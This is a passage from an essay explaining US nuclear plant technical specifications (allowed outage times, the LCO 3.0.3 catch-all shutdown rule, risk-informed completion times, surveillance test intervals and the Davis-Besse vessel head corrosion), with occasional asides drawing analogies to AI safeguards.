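Equipment is operable if it can perform its specified safety function and everything it depends on to do so also works. That includes instruments, controls, electrical power, cooling water and lubrication. A pump that starts normally is still inoperable if its bearings have no cooling. Without this rule, operators could count on a pump that would fail soon after an accident began.

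Under the 1980 definition, a pump needed both normal and emergency power to be operable. Read literally, this meant one broken generator would make every pump, valve and fan it served inoperable, each with its own deadline, so the NRC added a rule that let operators follow the generator's deadline instead. The 2021 definition requires only one of the two power sources, so a pump with a live connection to the grid stays operable when its generator breaks.

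A broken generator on one side of the plant and a broken pump on the other are a dangerous combination. Suppose generator A fails while pump B, which would run on generator B, is out for repair. If the grid also failed, pump A would have no power and pump B would not run. Operators who discover this combination have four hours before they must declare pump A inoperable too. The plant then has no operable pump of that kind, which for many systems means it must shut down. Under the 1980 rule, a pressurized water reactor in this position had to be in hot standby within one hour.

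For other support systems, operators follow only the support system's required actions, provided that they check whether the plant has lost an entire safety function. The standard also makes allowances for two kinds of hardware that protect equipment from hazards:

- Snubbers are shock absorbers that restrain pipes during an earthquake. If some stop working, operators may treat the pipes as operable for up to 72 hours when the fault affects one of the redundant sets of equipment, or 12 hours when it affects more than one.
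- Barriers, such as doors and walls that keep water or steam away from equipment, get up to 30 days, as long as at least one set of the equipment still has the protection it needs.

In both cases the company has to assess the risk and manage it.

The deadline normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant does not meet a limiting condition, for example because a generator is inoperable. If the generator broke three weeks earlier and nobody noticed, the plant still gets the full repair time from discovery, which is one reason to test generators regularly.

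The standard is stricter about overlapping failures. Suppose a specification allows 72 hours to repair one or more faulty valves, and another valve fails 60 hours after the first. If operators repair the first in time, they have until hour 96 to repair the second, which is the original deadline plus 24 hours. A fresh 72 hours would run to hour 132.

### Modes

The limiting conditions that apply at any moment depend on the state of the plant. The Westinghouse standard divides these states into six modes:

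| Mode | Name | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | Chain reaction running, above 5% of full power |
| 2 | Startup | Chain reaction running or nearly so, at 5% or less |
| 3 | Hot standby | Chain reaction stopped, coolant at 350°F or above |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Coolant between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Coolant at 200°F or below |
| 6 | Refuelling | Bolts on the vessel head not all fully tight |

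Each limiting condition lists the modes in which it applies. In Modes 1 to 4 a plant must have two separate connections to the grid and two diesel generators. In Modes 5 and 6, one of each is enough, since cooler fuel gives operators more time to react.

This is also why shutting down works as a remedy. Moving to a colder mode usually takes the plant out of the states in which the limiting condition applies, so the repair is no longer urgent.

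### The specification for AC power

Specification 3.8.1 covers the plant's four sources of AC power, which are the two offsite lines and the two generators. At plants that need them, it also covers the load sequencers, which connect pumps to a generator one after another to avoid overloading it. The table gives the main actions and deadlines in the 2021 standard.

| Out of service | Checks in the meantime | Time to repair |
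|---|---|---|
| One offsite line | The other line, within 1 hour and then every 8 hours | 72 hours |
| One generator | Both lines, within 1 hour and then every 8 hours; the other generator, within 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Both offsite lines | | 24 hours for one of them |
| One line and one generator | | 12 hours for either |
| Both generators | | 2 hours for one of them |
| One load sequencer | | 12 hours |
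| Three or four sources | | None; the catch-all rule applies immediately |
| Any of the above repair times missed | | Mode 3 within 6 hours and Mode 4 within 12 |

Suppose one of a plant's two generators breaks at noon on Monday. By one o'clock operators must confirm that both offsite lines have power and that their breakers are in the right positions. By noon on Tuesday they must either establish that the other generator does not have the same fault or start it to show that it works. The second check guards against a smaller version of what happened at Fukushima, where one cause disabled several generators. Contaminated fuel, for example, could stop both generators, which the single-failure criterion does not account for.

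The operators have until noon on Thursday to finish the repair. If they finish on Wednesday, the remaining actions no longer apply. If they miss the deadline, the reactor must be in Mode 3 by 6 p.m. that day and in Mode 4 by midnight.

The deadlines shorten as the plant loses its backups, and they also depend on which backups it loses. The plant has 24 hours if it loses its offsite lines but only 2 if it loses both generators. Without the generators, a grid failure would leave the emergency pumps with no power, and the plant's operators do not control the grid.

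Individual licences can differ from the standard. The plant in Lochbaum's example had seven days to repair a generator, and the NRC lets some companies calculate their own deadlines under an approved programme.

The default path stops at Mode 4 (hot shutdown), although the specification still applies there. A plant in Mode 4 can generally still use its steam generators to remove heat, so staying there for a repair may be no riskier than cooling down further. The standard allows this only while the plant is cooling down, so a company cannot use the allowance to warm a cold plant up into Mode 4 while the fault remains.

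### The catch-all rule

Specification 3.0.3 applies when a plant does not meet a limiting condition and none of the listed actions fits. It also applies when operators cannot complete the listed actions and have no other instruction, or when an individual specification requires its use. Operators have one hour to begin shutting down. They must reach Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 and Mode 5 within 37, all measured from the same starting point. They can stop the shutdown if they correct the problem along the way.

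As a result, operators have an instruction even for combinations of failures that nobody foresaw. The NRC's 1980 letter gives the example of the two systems that spray water into the containment to reduce its pressure. The specification had an action only for losing one of them, so a plant that lost both had to shut down.

The 1975 version of the rule required pressurized water reactors to be in hot standby within one hour, with no added time to prepare, according to *Proposal to Revise LCO 3.0.3* (Murry, 2020), a presentation for an industry task force. The NRC added the hour of preparation in 1980 so that operators could organize an orderly shutdown and warn grid managers.

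Plants rarely use 3.0.3. Murry counted 92 shutdowns required by technical specifications between 2010 and 2019, about one for every eleven years of reactor operation. Plants began only 15 of them under 3.0.3 and completed seven of those. Of the 61 plants, 18 had no required shutdown of any kind, and one had seven.

The task force used these figures to argue that the rule was out of date. Most safety equipment is on standby, so losing it does not disturb a reactor that is running steadily, but shutting down does, because operators have to stop some systems and start others in quick succession. Before a planned shutdown, a crew might spend a full shift rehearsing on a simulator. Under 3.0.3, the crew might have an hour to prepare, with only the operators already on site. People make more mistakes on urgent tasks they seldom perform.

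The best support for this argument is an exception in the standard. Auxiliary feedwater pumps supply the steam generators when the main supply stops, which lets the plant remove heat from the fuel after a shutdown. If all of these pumps are out, the standard suspends 3.0.3 and every other requirement to change mode until one set works again, because shutting down could make the plant less safe. Reactor designers know what a safe state looks like, yet the NRC still had to allow for a case in which moving towards it was the wrong response. Anyone proposing a catch-all rule for AI would first have to decide what the safe state is.

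Still, the argument has limits. Standby equipment matters only when something goes wrong, but a plant that has lost all its emergency cooling has little protection against a broken pipe for as long as it keeps running. Companies also lose revenue when they shut down, which may give them a reason to favor the argument. Seven completed shutdowns in about a thousand reactor-years is a small burden, but too few to show whether hurried shutdowns are dangerous.

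The task force originally wanted 24 hours to prepare. By late 2024, according to the NRC's *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* (Honcharik, 2024), it was proposing six hours, or 24 if the company showed that the added risk was acceptable. The task force planned to treat the risk as acceptable if it added less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage and the company took steps to manage it. NRC staff asked the task force to consider a separate cap on the risk at any one moment, so that the most dangerous failures would still lead to a prompt shutdown.

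The NRC has since approved a later revision, which the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025) lists among the approved changes. Each company still has to apply to use it. The owner of the Callaway plant in Missouri has applied, according to the NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026). The hours in the catch-all rule will therefore probably begin to differ between plants.

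### Starting up with something broken

A company with 72 hours to repair a generator might be tempted to start the reactor first and finish the repair while it is running. Specification 3.0.4 restricts this. While a plant does not meet a limiting condition, it may not enter a mode in which that condition applies, with three exceptions:

- the required actions would let the plant stay in that mode indefinitely;
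- the company has assessed the risk, found it acceptable and taken any precautions it needs;
- the individual specification makes its own allowance.

The rule never prevents a plant from shutting down.

The exception for assessed risk covers much of the equipment in the specifications. It lets a company do what the rule otherwise forbids, provided that the company has done the assessment. A note in specification 3.8.1 excludes the generators, so a company cannot use the exception to leave cold shutdown with one generator broken and rely on the 72 hours.

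### The same structure in Part 53

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, which took effect in 2026, offers a licensing route for new commercial reactors, including designs that do not use water as a coolant. Its section on technical specifications, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, keeps limiting conditions, surveillance requirements, design features and administrative controls. It also keeps the existing rule for when a limiting condition is not met.

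Part 53 requires "operating limits" that protect the plant's ability to perform its safety functions, rather than safety limits on the variables that protect physical barriers. Operating limits are more useful for a design without cladding, such as a reactor with liquid fuel. Companies must also limit the amount of radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems if an accident could release too much of it. The section does not itself repeat the older rule that a plant needs the NRC's authorization to restart after exceeding a limit.

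Part 53 also replaces the four criteria with a classification. All equipment classified as safety-related, which broadly means the plant relies on it in design basis accidents, needs a limiting condition. Other equipment that matters to safety comes under separate controls, which the company must establish and maintain. Something like the remote shutdown system could plausibly end up in that second group, depending on the design. The company would then use its own process to decide on changes to the equipment's configuration, and that process must identify who has the authority to make them.

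## Where allowed outage times come from

The safety analysis shows why a plant needs two diesel generators, but neither it nor the single-failure criterion determines how long one may stay broken. Someone therefore had to choose the 72-hour limit in the standard specifications, and the AEC staff published their reasons in 1974.

### The 1974 guide

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Availability of Electric Power Sources* (1974) is a guide to what operators should do when a plant loses part of its electricity supply. Its deadlines, from 72 hours with one source missing down to 2 hours with no generators, still appear in the standard specification for AC power. The staff described them as current practice, and recently licensed plants already had similar restrictions, so the numbers may be slightly older than the guide. The guide's first revision was the NRC's *Availability of Electric Power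 Sources* (2012).

A plant missing one power source has lost only a backup, so the staff thought it could keep running for a limited time. Losing an offsite line is worse than losing a generator in one respect, because lines are available more of the time. However, a company can usually restore a line much faster than it can repair a generator. The staff decided that these two considerations roughly cancelled out and gave both cases 72 hours. They made an exception for lines lost to causes such as an ice storm or a forest fire, which might bring down the other line as well. In those cases operators were to act as if they had lost both lines.

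The staff set the shorter deadlines in the same way:

- A plant with no offsite lines still has both generators, and the safety analysis already assumes that the grid fails during an accident. The staff allowed 24 hours.
- A plant with one line and one generator has two different kinds of source, which looks more reliable. But a single fault in the equipment that distributes the power could cut off both, and the onsite supply has no backup. The staff allowed 12 hours.
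- A plant with no generators depends entirely on the grid, and the sudden loss of a large power station can destabilize the grid. An immediate shutdown could therefore cause the blackout that the operators fear. The staff allowed 2 hours, so that the company could attempt a repair while grid managers prepared for the loss of the plant.

These arguments explain why one deadline should be longer than another, but not why the longest is 72 hours rather than 60 or 100. The guide contains no estimate of the probability of an accident. In its later Bases for Westinghouse plants, the NRC justified the 72 hours by the capability of the remaining sources, a reasonable time for repairs, and the low probability of a design basis accident in the meantime. Those reasons are true, but they would support 48 or 96 hours about as well.

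In a 1994 handbook for the NRC on better ways to set these requirements, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote that the existing ones were generally based on deterministic analysis and engineering judgement. They added that experience had shown some were unnecessarily strict and a few were possibly bad for safety.

Still, the 1974 guide was careful to set conditions as well as a deadline. A plant could use the 72 hours only if the grid was strong enough that one more failure would not cut off all offsite power. Otherwise, operators had to reduce the reactor to its lowest stable power and then had 48 hours. The staff also pointed out that a company could use the time to move an unavoidable shutdown from peak demand to a period of lower demand, when the grid would cope better.

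The guide limited the deadlines to repairs. Companies were supposed to wait until the reactor was in cold shutdown or refuelling before taking a generator apart for planned maintenance. That restriction did not last. According to the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), companies by then often asked for longer deadlines so that they could do planned maintenance while the reactor was running. To justify the longer deadlines, they needed a better argument than the time a repair would reasonably take.

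### Calculating the added risk

The argument came from probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a grid failure, and estimate from operating records how often each one happens. For each event they work out which combinations of equipment failures and human errors would damage the core, and estimate the probability of each equipment failure from the records of similar pumps, valves and generators. They multiply the event's frequency by the probabilities in each combination, then add up the results. The total is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor-year.

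A simplified example with invented figures shows what a broken generator does to the total. Suppose that:

- the grid fails once in 25 years;
- a generator fails to start once in 100 attempts;
- when a plant has no AC power at all, there is a one in five chance that the core suffers damage before power returns.

With two generators available, the frequency of core damage by this path is 1/25 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/5, or 8×10⁻⁷ a year. With one generator broken, only the other has to fail, so one factor of 1/100 disappears and the frequency is 8×10⁻⁵ a year. If the plant's core damage frequency from all causes is normally 2×10⁻⁵ a year, or one accident in 50,000 years, it rises to about 1×10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 years, while the generator is out.

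A high frequency matters less if it lasts only a short time, so the quantity of interest is:

added risk = (core damage frequency with the equipment out − baseline frequency) × time out

The frequencies are per year, so the time must be in years. Running the plant for three days with one generator adds (1×10⁻⁴ − 2×10⁻⁵) × 3/365, or about 6.6×10⁻⁷, to the probability of core damage.

| Time with one generator out | Added probability of core damage |
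|---|---|
| 3 days | 6.6×10⁻⁷ |
| 7 days | 1.5×10⁻⁶ |
| 14 days | 3.1×10⁻⁶ |
| 30 days | 6.6×10⁻⁶ |

In the 2011 edition of its guide, the NRC treats an added probability below 10⁻⁶ each time the equipment is out as small enough to support a permanent change in a deadline. The added probability of a large early release of radioactive material, meaning one that happens before people nearby could leave, should be below 10⁻⁷. The company in the example would reach 10⁻⁶ in about 4.6 days. The NRC expects companies to choose customary lengths such as 72 hours, 7 days or 14 days, because these are easier to schedule and audit. The company would therefore keep its existing 72 hours. To justify 14 days, it would have to cut the added risk from a broken generator to about a third of its current level, perhaps by installing another generator.

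The guide allows up to 10⁻⁵ for a one-time extension if the company takes effective measures to compensate. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) has since replaced that edition.

The result depends heavily on how reliably the generators start. In *Item B-56*, the NRC recorded that generators at operating plants had once started successfully only about 94% of the time, against a goal of 99% for new plants. If the example uses 94% and nothing else changes, three days with one generator out add about 3.7×10⁻⁶, nearly four times the guideline of 10⁻⁶, which the plant would reach in about 19 hours. The generators in service when the AEC's staff chose 72 hours were probably nearer to 94% than 99%, and the staff had no calculation of this kind to test their choice. The example is too crude to show that they were wrong, but it shows that the same deadline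 can be acceptable at one plant and doubtful at another.

Choosing 10⁻⁶ also took judgement. The NRC adopted it to be consistent with an industry guide on maintenance, and describes its guideline values as approximate. With the calculation, regulators judge how much risk is acceptable rather than how long each deadline should be. This is an improvement, because they can apply the same amount of risk to a generator, a pump and a valve, and can explain why one gets three days and another fourteen.

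The calculation also involves some judgement. A company that proposes a longer deadline has no record of how long its repairs will take under it, and a crew with 14 days may hurry less than a crew with three, so analysts have to assume a repair time. The specifications do not usually limit how often a company can use a deadline, so it must also show that the added risk over a year is small. The NRC tells companies not to submit requests that rely on risk assessment alone. They must also show that safety margins remain adequate, that the plant still has several independent ways to perform each safety function, and that they will avoid having dangerous combinations of equipment out of service at the same time.

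### Deadlines that change with the plant

A generator repair is more dangerous when a feedwater pump is also out of service, but fixed deadlines can account for only the few such combinations listed in the table of required actions. Since 2007 the NRC has let companies calculate some deadlines when a failure occurs, based on the plant's condition that day. These deadlines are called risk-informed completion times.

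The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out the method in a 2006 guideline, NEI 06-09. The South Texas Project was the first plant to use it. An industry task force then prepared a model application, TSTF-505, so that other companies could ask for the same programme. The NRC made the model application available in 2012 but suspended its approval in November 2016, after reviewers found problems while examining individual applications. The industry submitted a revised version in 2018, which the NRC approved. Dozens of American reactors now have permission to use the programme.

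The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* describes the revised version, which keeps the original deadline in the specification but lets operators calculate a longer one if they expect to miss it. The longer deadline can run until the added probability of core damage reaches 10⁻⁵, ten times the guideline for a permanent change. The higher figure is allowed on the grounds that the company is tracking the condition of the plant and taking precautions. A generator repair in the example would reach 10⁻⁵ after about 46 days, but no calculated deadline can exceed 30 days.

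Operators must recalculate the deadline whenever the plant's condition changes in a way that could increase the risk. Suppose that on the tenth day of the generator repair a feedwater pump fails, and the core damage frequency rises to 5×10⁻⁴ a year. The plant has used about 2.2×10⁻⁶ of its 10⁻⁵. At the new frequency it will use the rest in about six days, so the deadline moves from day 30 to day 16. Operators must do this calculation before they take a pump out of service themselves. After an unexpected failure they have 12 hours, or the length of the original deadline if that is shorter. If they find that the new deadline has already passed, they must start the shutdown that the specification requires.

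The programme has a special rule for failures that might have a shared cause. Suppose one in twenty generator failures comes from something, such as contaminated fuel, that would also disable the other generator. Until the operators know why the first one broke, the chance that the second will also fail to start is about 6% instead of 1%. In the example, this cuts the calculated deadline from 46 days to about eight. If operators have not ruled out a shared cause by the original deadline, they must either include the higher probability in the calculation or take extra measures to protect the remaining equipment.

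The programme doesn't apply when a plant has lost a safety function entirely. A company cannot use its model to justify a week with both generators out of service. This restriction is one of the more valuable parts of the scheme because it holds even if the model is wrong.

Precautions are supposed to begin well before the deadline. The draft method that NRC staff reviewed had companies start them after a tenth of the calculated time, which the staff worked out as 72 hours for a 30-day deadline. For example, a company might postpone work on the other generator or avoid jobs that could disturb the connection to the grid.

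Calculated deadlines can only lengthen the original one. If the model showed that 72 hours was too long for a particular combination of failures, the specification would still allow 72 hours, although a separate maintenance rule requires the company to assess and manage the risk. Calculated deadlines are also harder to check than fixed ones, because an inspector has to examine the model, the list of equipment out of service and the assumptions about shared causes of failure. When a company gets the calculation wrong, NRC inspectors judge how serious the error was by the added probability of core damage that it failed to count.

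### When shutting down is the greater risk

All of these calculations compare a plant that keeps running with the same plant in good repair. But the practical alternative to running with a broken generator is shutting down, which has its own risks. The AEC's staff wrote in 1974 that continuing to run for a limited time might be safer than stopping at once.

Mankamo, Kim and Samanta tested the idea in a study for the NRC, *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown* (1993). They looked at a boiling water reactor with faults in its residual heat removal system, which cools the fuel after a shutdown, and in the service water that supports it. They compared the risk of shutting the reactor down with the risk of running it for a normal repair time while giving the repairs priority. When the heat removal systems were badly degraded, shutting down could be riskier. That is because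 a running reactor gets rid of its heat through the turbine and condenser, while a shutdown makes the plant depend on the degraded systems.

Plants shut down in stages, and most of the later changes to the specifications concern the stage at which they stop. The original rules sent plants to cold shutdown. To get there, operators at a pressurized water reactor must switch from cooling through the steam generators to cooling through the residual heat removal system. Schrader, Browning and colleagues (2010), writing for the industry task force in *Response to NRC Request for Additional Information Regarding TSTF-432*, explained why this could be dangerous at Westinghouse plants. The switch raises the chance of losing cooling or losing water from the coolant circuit. Once the plant is cold, a grid failure leaves it dependent on its diesel generators to remove heat. In hot shutdown it can still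 use a feedwater pump driven by a steam turbine, which doesn't need AC power.

A plant that shuts down because of a broken generator would therefore depend more on its remaining generator if it cooled down further. Regulators had chosen the rule as the safe response, but it made the plant less safe in the situation where it was most likely to apply.

In April 2000, the owners of Combustion Engineering plants proposed stopping in hot shutdown, and the NRC approved their analysis in July 2001. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009) lists 26 specifications affected at those plants, including the one for AC power. The task force argued that, based on past events, the risk of core damage during shutdown cooling was "not negligible". The NRC approved the analysis for Westinghouse plants in March 2010, with conditions. The main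 purpose of staying in hot shutdown had to be a short repair, the steam-driven pump had to be available, and operators needed procedures for removing heat if the steam generators stopped working.

The new rules also had gaps, which reviewers took some time to find. After the NRC raised the question in late 2002, the task force found two specifications that would have let a plant stay in hot shutdown after losing a whole safety function, and it restored the requirement to go to cold shutdown in those cases. In 2009 the NRC noticed a less obvious problem. Because the required actions now ended in hot shutdown, a company could have used one of the exceptions in specification 3.0.4 to warm a cold plant up to hot shutdown without assessing the risk. The NRC asked for a note in each affected specification to prevent this.

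Companies also gain from these changes, because a plant that stays hot can return to power sooner. The task force's forms list the benefit as "Shortens Outages". The companies' interest is a reason to check the analysis closely, but the physical argument about the steam-driven pump doesn't depend on who makes it. The NRC's conditions also tie the permission to the equipment that the argument relies on.

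### How far to trust the numbers

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full risk assessment of American reactors. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public with the danger from meteorites.

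Critics objected that nobody could know the risk so precisely, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In September 1978 the group reported that it could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because of inadequate data and poor statistical methods. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's overall risk estimate reliable.

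The review group still considered risk assessment the best tool available for comparing accidents, and it wanted the NRC to use it more. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks, and the group complained that this finding had had too little effect on the NRC's priorities. The accident at Three Mile Island six months later was of the kind that Rasmussen's study had stressed.

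An allowed outage time depends on the difference between a plant's baseline risk and its risk with the equipment out. The NRC argues that uncertainty affects this result less than it affects the results for changes to a plant's design, because most errors in the model affect both risks.

That is partly right. Suppose analysts left out a tsunami that would flood both generators whether or not one was under repair. The omission makes both figures too low by the same amount, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The calculated deadline would be reasonable even though the estimate of the plant's total risk was badly wrong. But other errors don't cancel. If the grid fails three times as often as the analysts assumed, the added risk is three times as high, and the company in the example would use up 10⁻⁶ in a day and a half instead of 4.6 days.

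Operating experience can correct some of these errors. Companies test generators often enough to know how reliably they start, and grid failures are common enough to count. AI developers know far less about how often their safeguards fail. Nobody can check the total core damage frequency against experience in the same way. American commercial reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core damage accident. At a frequency of 2×10⁻⁵ a year, we would expect about 0.1 accidents over that period, and at ten times that frequency, still slightly less than one. The record is therefore compatible with either figure.

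The NRC accepts that risk estimates are too uncertain to be the only basis for a decision. Its main answer is defence in depth, which means having several independent ways to protect the public so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. Analysts cannot put a probability on a failure that nobody has thought of, but a second generator or an intact containment may still help if it happens. A company that wants a longer deadline must therefore preserve these protections even if fewer seem sufficient in its model.

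The 30-day cap also gives some protection if the model underestimates the risk, but less than it appears to. In the example, the calculated deadline is 46 days, so a 30-day repair would exceed the 10⁻⁵ budget if the real added risk were more than about 50% higher than calculated. If the real risk were three times the calculated figure, the repair would add about 2×10⁻⁵, twice the budget. Estimates of core damage frequency can easily be wrong by that much. The cap still prevents an optimistic model from justifying a repair that lasts for months.

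## How a plant knows it is inside its limits

A standby diesel generator sits idle for most of the year, so a fault can go unnoticed, and the time allowed for repair starts only when someone finds it. Surveillance requirements are meant to find these hidden faults. Each one prescribes a test, an acceptance value and how often to run the test.

### Three tests

In its standard specifications for Westinghouse plants, the NRC requires operators to start each diesel generator every 31 days. The generator must settle at the right voltage and at a frequency within 2% of 60 hertz. Operators then connect it to the grid and run it near full load for at least an hour. Every 184 days they also time the start, and the generator must reach its minimum voltage and frequency within about 10 seconds. The time limit comes from the safety analysis, which assumes the emergency pumps will have power soon after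 a large pipe breaks.

The monthly test does not include the 10-second limit because fast starts from cold wear out the engine, which is why the NRC cut back on them in the 1980s. Operators run the fast-start test less often because it does the most damage, although it best imitates an accident.

The second example is the time control rods take to fall when the reactor trips. Whenever operators have removed the vessel head, they must time every rod's fall from its highest position before they restart the reactor. A typical limit is 2.2 seconds. For this test, the coolant must be at 500°F or hotter with all the coolant pumps running, since water flowing up through the core slows the rods. While the reactor is running, operators instead move each rod at least ten steps every 92 days. This shows that the rod isn't stuck, but measuring its fall time requires shutting the reactor down.

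The third test is for leaks. Every 72 hours operators hold the plant steady, track the water levels in the coolant system and calculate how fast it is losing water. They subtract the leaks they know about, such as seepage past a valve into a collection tank. The remainder is called unidentified leakage, and the limit is 1 gallon a minute. A separate limit allows no leakage through the metal of the coolant pressure boundary, for example through a crack in a pipe.

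The NRC explains in the Bases that a leak of 1 gallon a minute is a reasonable minimum for the monitoring equipment to detect in a reasonable time. The limit is therefore based on what the instruments can detect, not on when a leak becomes dangerous. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it set a threshold at the lowest level its tests could detect.

Other intervals vary widely. For example, operators check the level of a water tank every 12 hours and check containment spray nozzles for blockages every 10 years (Nguyen and Kitzmiller, 2016, *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*).

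### Failed, late and missed tests

If a generator fails its test, the plant no longer meets the limiting condition, and the operators must begin the required actions. Suppose a generator takes 11 seconds to start instead of the required 10. It would probably still be useful in an accident, but the safety analysis has not shown that the plant is safe with an 11-second start. If operators could decide that the result was close enough, the limit would depend on who was on shift. The company can ask to change the acceptance value, but until the value changes, a generator that fails to meet it is inoperable.

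The same applies when operators learn of a failure without doing a test. The NRC distinguishes between performing a surveillance requirement and meeting it. A generator with a broken fuel line does not meet its requirement, even if it passed its test last week and the next one is three weeks away.

Operators may run a test late by up to 25% of its interval, counting from the last time they ran it. A 31-day test can wait almost 39 days, and a 12-hour check can wait 15 hours. The extension makes scheduling easier and lets operators avoid testing at a bad moment. The NRC does not intend companies to use it routinely. A company that always took it in full would run each generator's 31-day test about nine times a year instead of twelve.

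Strictly, a missed test also counts as a failure to meet the limiting condition. But the equipment usually works, and shutting down a reactor over a missed test might add more risk than it removes. A company that discovers a missed test has 24 hours from the discovery, or one full test interval if that is longer, to do it. The company must reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and if it takes more than 24 hours it must assess and manage the risk.

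Suppose operators have to test a generator every 31 days. They tested it on 1 March and forgot the next test, which they could have done as late as 8 April. If they notice on 20 April, they may have until 21 May to test it, 81 days after the last test. That is generous. It is defensible for a generator with a good record, but it relies on the company being honest about what it expects the test to show.

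### Who sets the interval

The length of the interval matters because a fault can be present for some time before a test reveals it. If a fault is equally likely to arise on any day, it will on average have existed for half the interval when the operators find it. The chance that a generator is broken without anyone knowing is therefore roughly:

hidden failure probability = test interval ÷ (2 × average time between faults)

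In the earlier example of core damage after a grid failure, each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. With monthly tests, that corresponds to one hidden fault about every 1,550 days. The table shows how the example changes if the company tests less often and all else stays the same.

| Test interval | Chance that a generator fails | Core damage frequency by this path (per year) | Increase (per year) |
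|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 1.0% | 8×10⁻⁷ | – |
| 46 days | 1.5% | 1.8×10⁻⁶ | 1.0×10⁻⁶ |
| 62 days | 2.0% | 3.2×10⁻⁶ | 2.4×10⁻⁶ |
| 92 days | 3.0% | 7.0×10⁻⁶ | 6.2×10⁻⁶ |

Doubling the interval makes this kind of accident four times as likely, because both generators have to fail. NRC guidance treats an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ a year as very small, so on these figures the company could justify an interval of about 46 days.

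Many companies can now make such changes themselves. Under a programme the industry calls Initiative 5b, the tests and acceptance values stay in the technical specifications, but most of the intervals move to a list the company controls. Nguyen and Kitzmiller, who work for Westinghouse, explain that a company can then change an interval without NRC review if it follows a method the NRC has approved.

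Analysts first check whether the plant's risk model includes the equipment. If it does, they calculate the increase in the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material. If it doesn't, they may argue qualitatively that the effect is negligible or calculate a pessimistic upper bound, which must be below 10⁻⁷ a year for core damage and 10⁻⁸ a year for large early releases. A company panel then considers the result together with safety margins and other protections, and the company monitors the equipment after the change.

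The analysts also repeat the calculation with the failure probabilities tripled. For the 46-day interval in the example, the calculated increase in core damage frequency then goes from about 1×10⁻⁶ to about 1.5×10⁻⁵. After a result like that, the company should consider a shorter interval, but the method allows it to proceed if the original calculation was within the limits and the panel accepts other reasons for confidence.

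One example in the paper shows how much the result depends on the choice of risk measure. After an accident, the spray additive system helps remove radioactive iodine from the air inside the containment. The analysts wanted to test its valves every 36 months instead of every 18. They concluded that this would not affect risk, since the system does not prevent core damage and reduces only the iodine in a release that would count as large anyway. These risk measures leave out the system's main purpose. The panel is supposed to notice such omissions, because it has to look beyond the calculation.

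Under the programme, fewer tests mean less wear, less time with equipment out of service and lower radiation doses for workers. Companies also save money and can shorten their refuelling outages, and Westinghouse sells services to help them do this. The disadvantage is that the licence still shows what the company must test but no longer how often.

### The cavity at Davis-Besse

Tests done to meet surveillance requirements can miss serious damage. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the reactor vessel lost a large piece of its steel lid while measured leakage stayed within the limit.

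The lid, called the vessel head, was carbon steel 6.63 inches thick with a thin stainless steel lining inside. Control rods passed through it in nozzles about 4 inches wide. The coolant contained boric acid, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. When coolant escapes through a crack, the water turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Under some conditions, the acid corrodes carbon steel quickly.

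In early 2002, contractors were repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant during a refuelling outage. As they withdrew their cutting machine from one nozzle, the nozzle tipped sideways, although several inches of steel should have held it in place. On 5 March the company found a cavity beside the nozzle, 20 to 30 square inches in area, that went through the full thickness of the carbon steel to the stainless steel lining. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, only the lining had been holding back the coolant there, at a normal pressure of about 2,150 psig, and it was not designed to do that. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had a loss-of-coolant accident.

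The plant had exceeded its limit of zero leakage through the pressure boundary, but nobody knew. Its water balance showed how much coolant was missing but not where it had gone, so it could not distinguish a leaking crack from a leaking gasket. The total was rarely more than 0.2 gallons a minute, a fifth of the limit for unidentified leakage. The main exception was in 1998 and 1999, after the company modified some valve piping. The company's *Root Cause Analysis Report* charts the daily readings from June 2000 to February 2002 on a scale that ends at 0.4 gallons a minute.

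Tests in the early 1990s had already shown that boric acid from a nozzle leak could remove about 4 inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for the plant's instruments to measure. At that rate the acid would go through the reactor vessel head in about 20 months, less than the two years Davis-Besse ran between refuelling outages. Some NRC staff knew about the tests, but the results were not widely known in the agency.

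The industry and the NRC had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and concluded that staff would see boric acid deposits during inspections long before the head was in danger. The NRC also recommended that companies consider equipment able to detect leaks much smaller than 1 gallon a minute, but no American plant installed it. Safety therefore depended on people inspecting the head, and at Davis-Besse they did not inspect all of it. The company treated removing boric acid as decontamination work and let the outage schedule influence how much of the head it cleaned.

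Boric acid from the leak also coated the coolers that control the air temperature in the containment and affected the radiation monitors, which are part of the leak detection system. The technical specifications required both to be operable, so the staff repeatedly treated these symptoms of the leak to keep the equipment working and avoid a shutdown. In doing so, they complied with those specifications. Any rule that requires a detector to be working has this weakness, because people can satisfy it by clearing away the evidence of what the detector is there to find.

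### The deferred inspection

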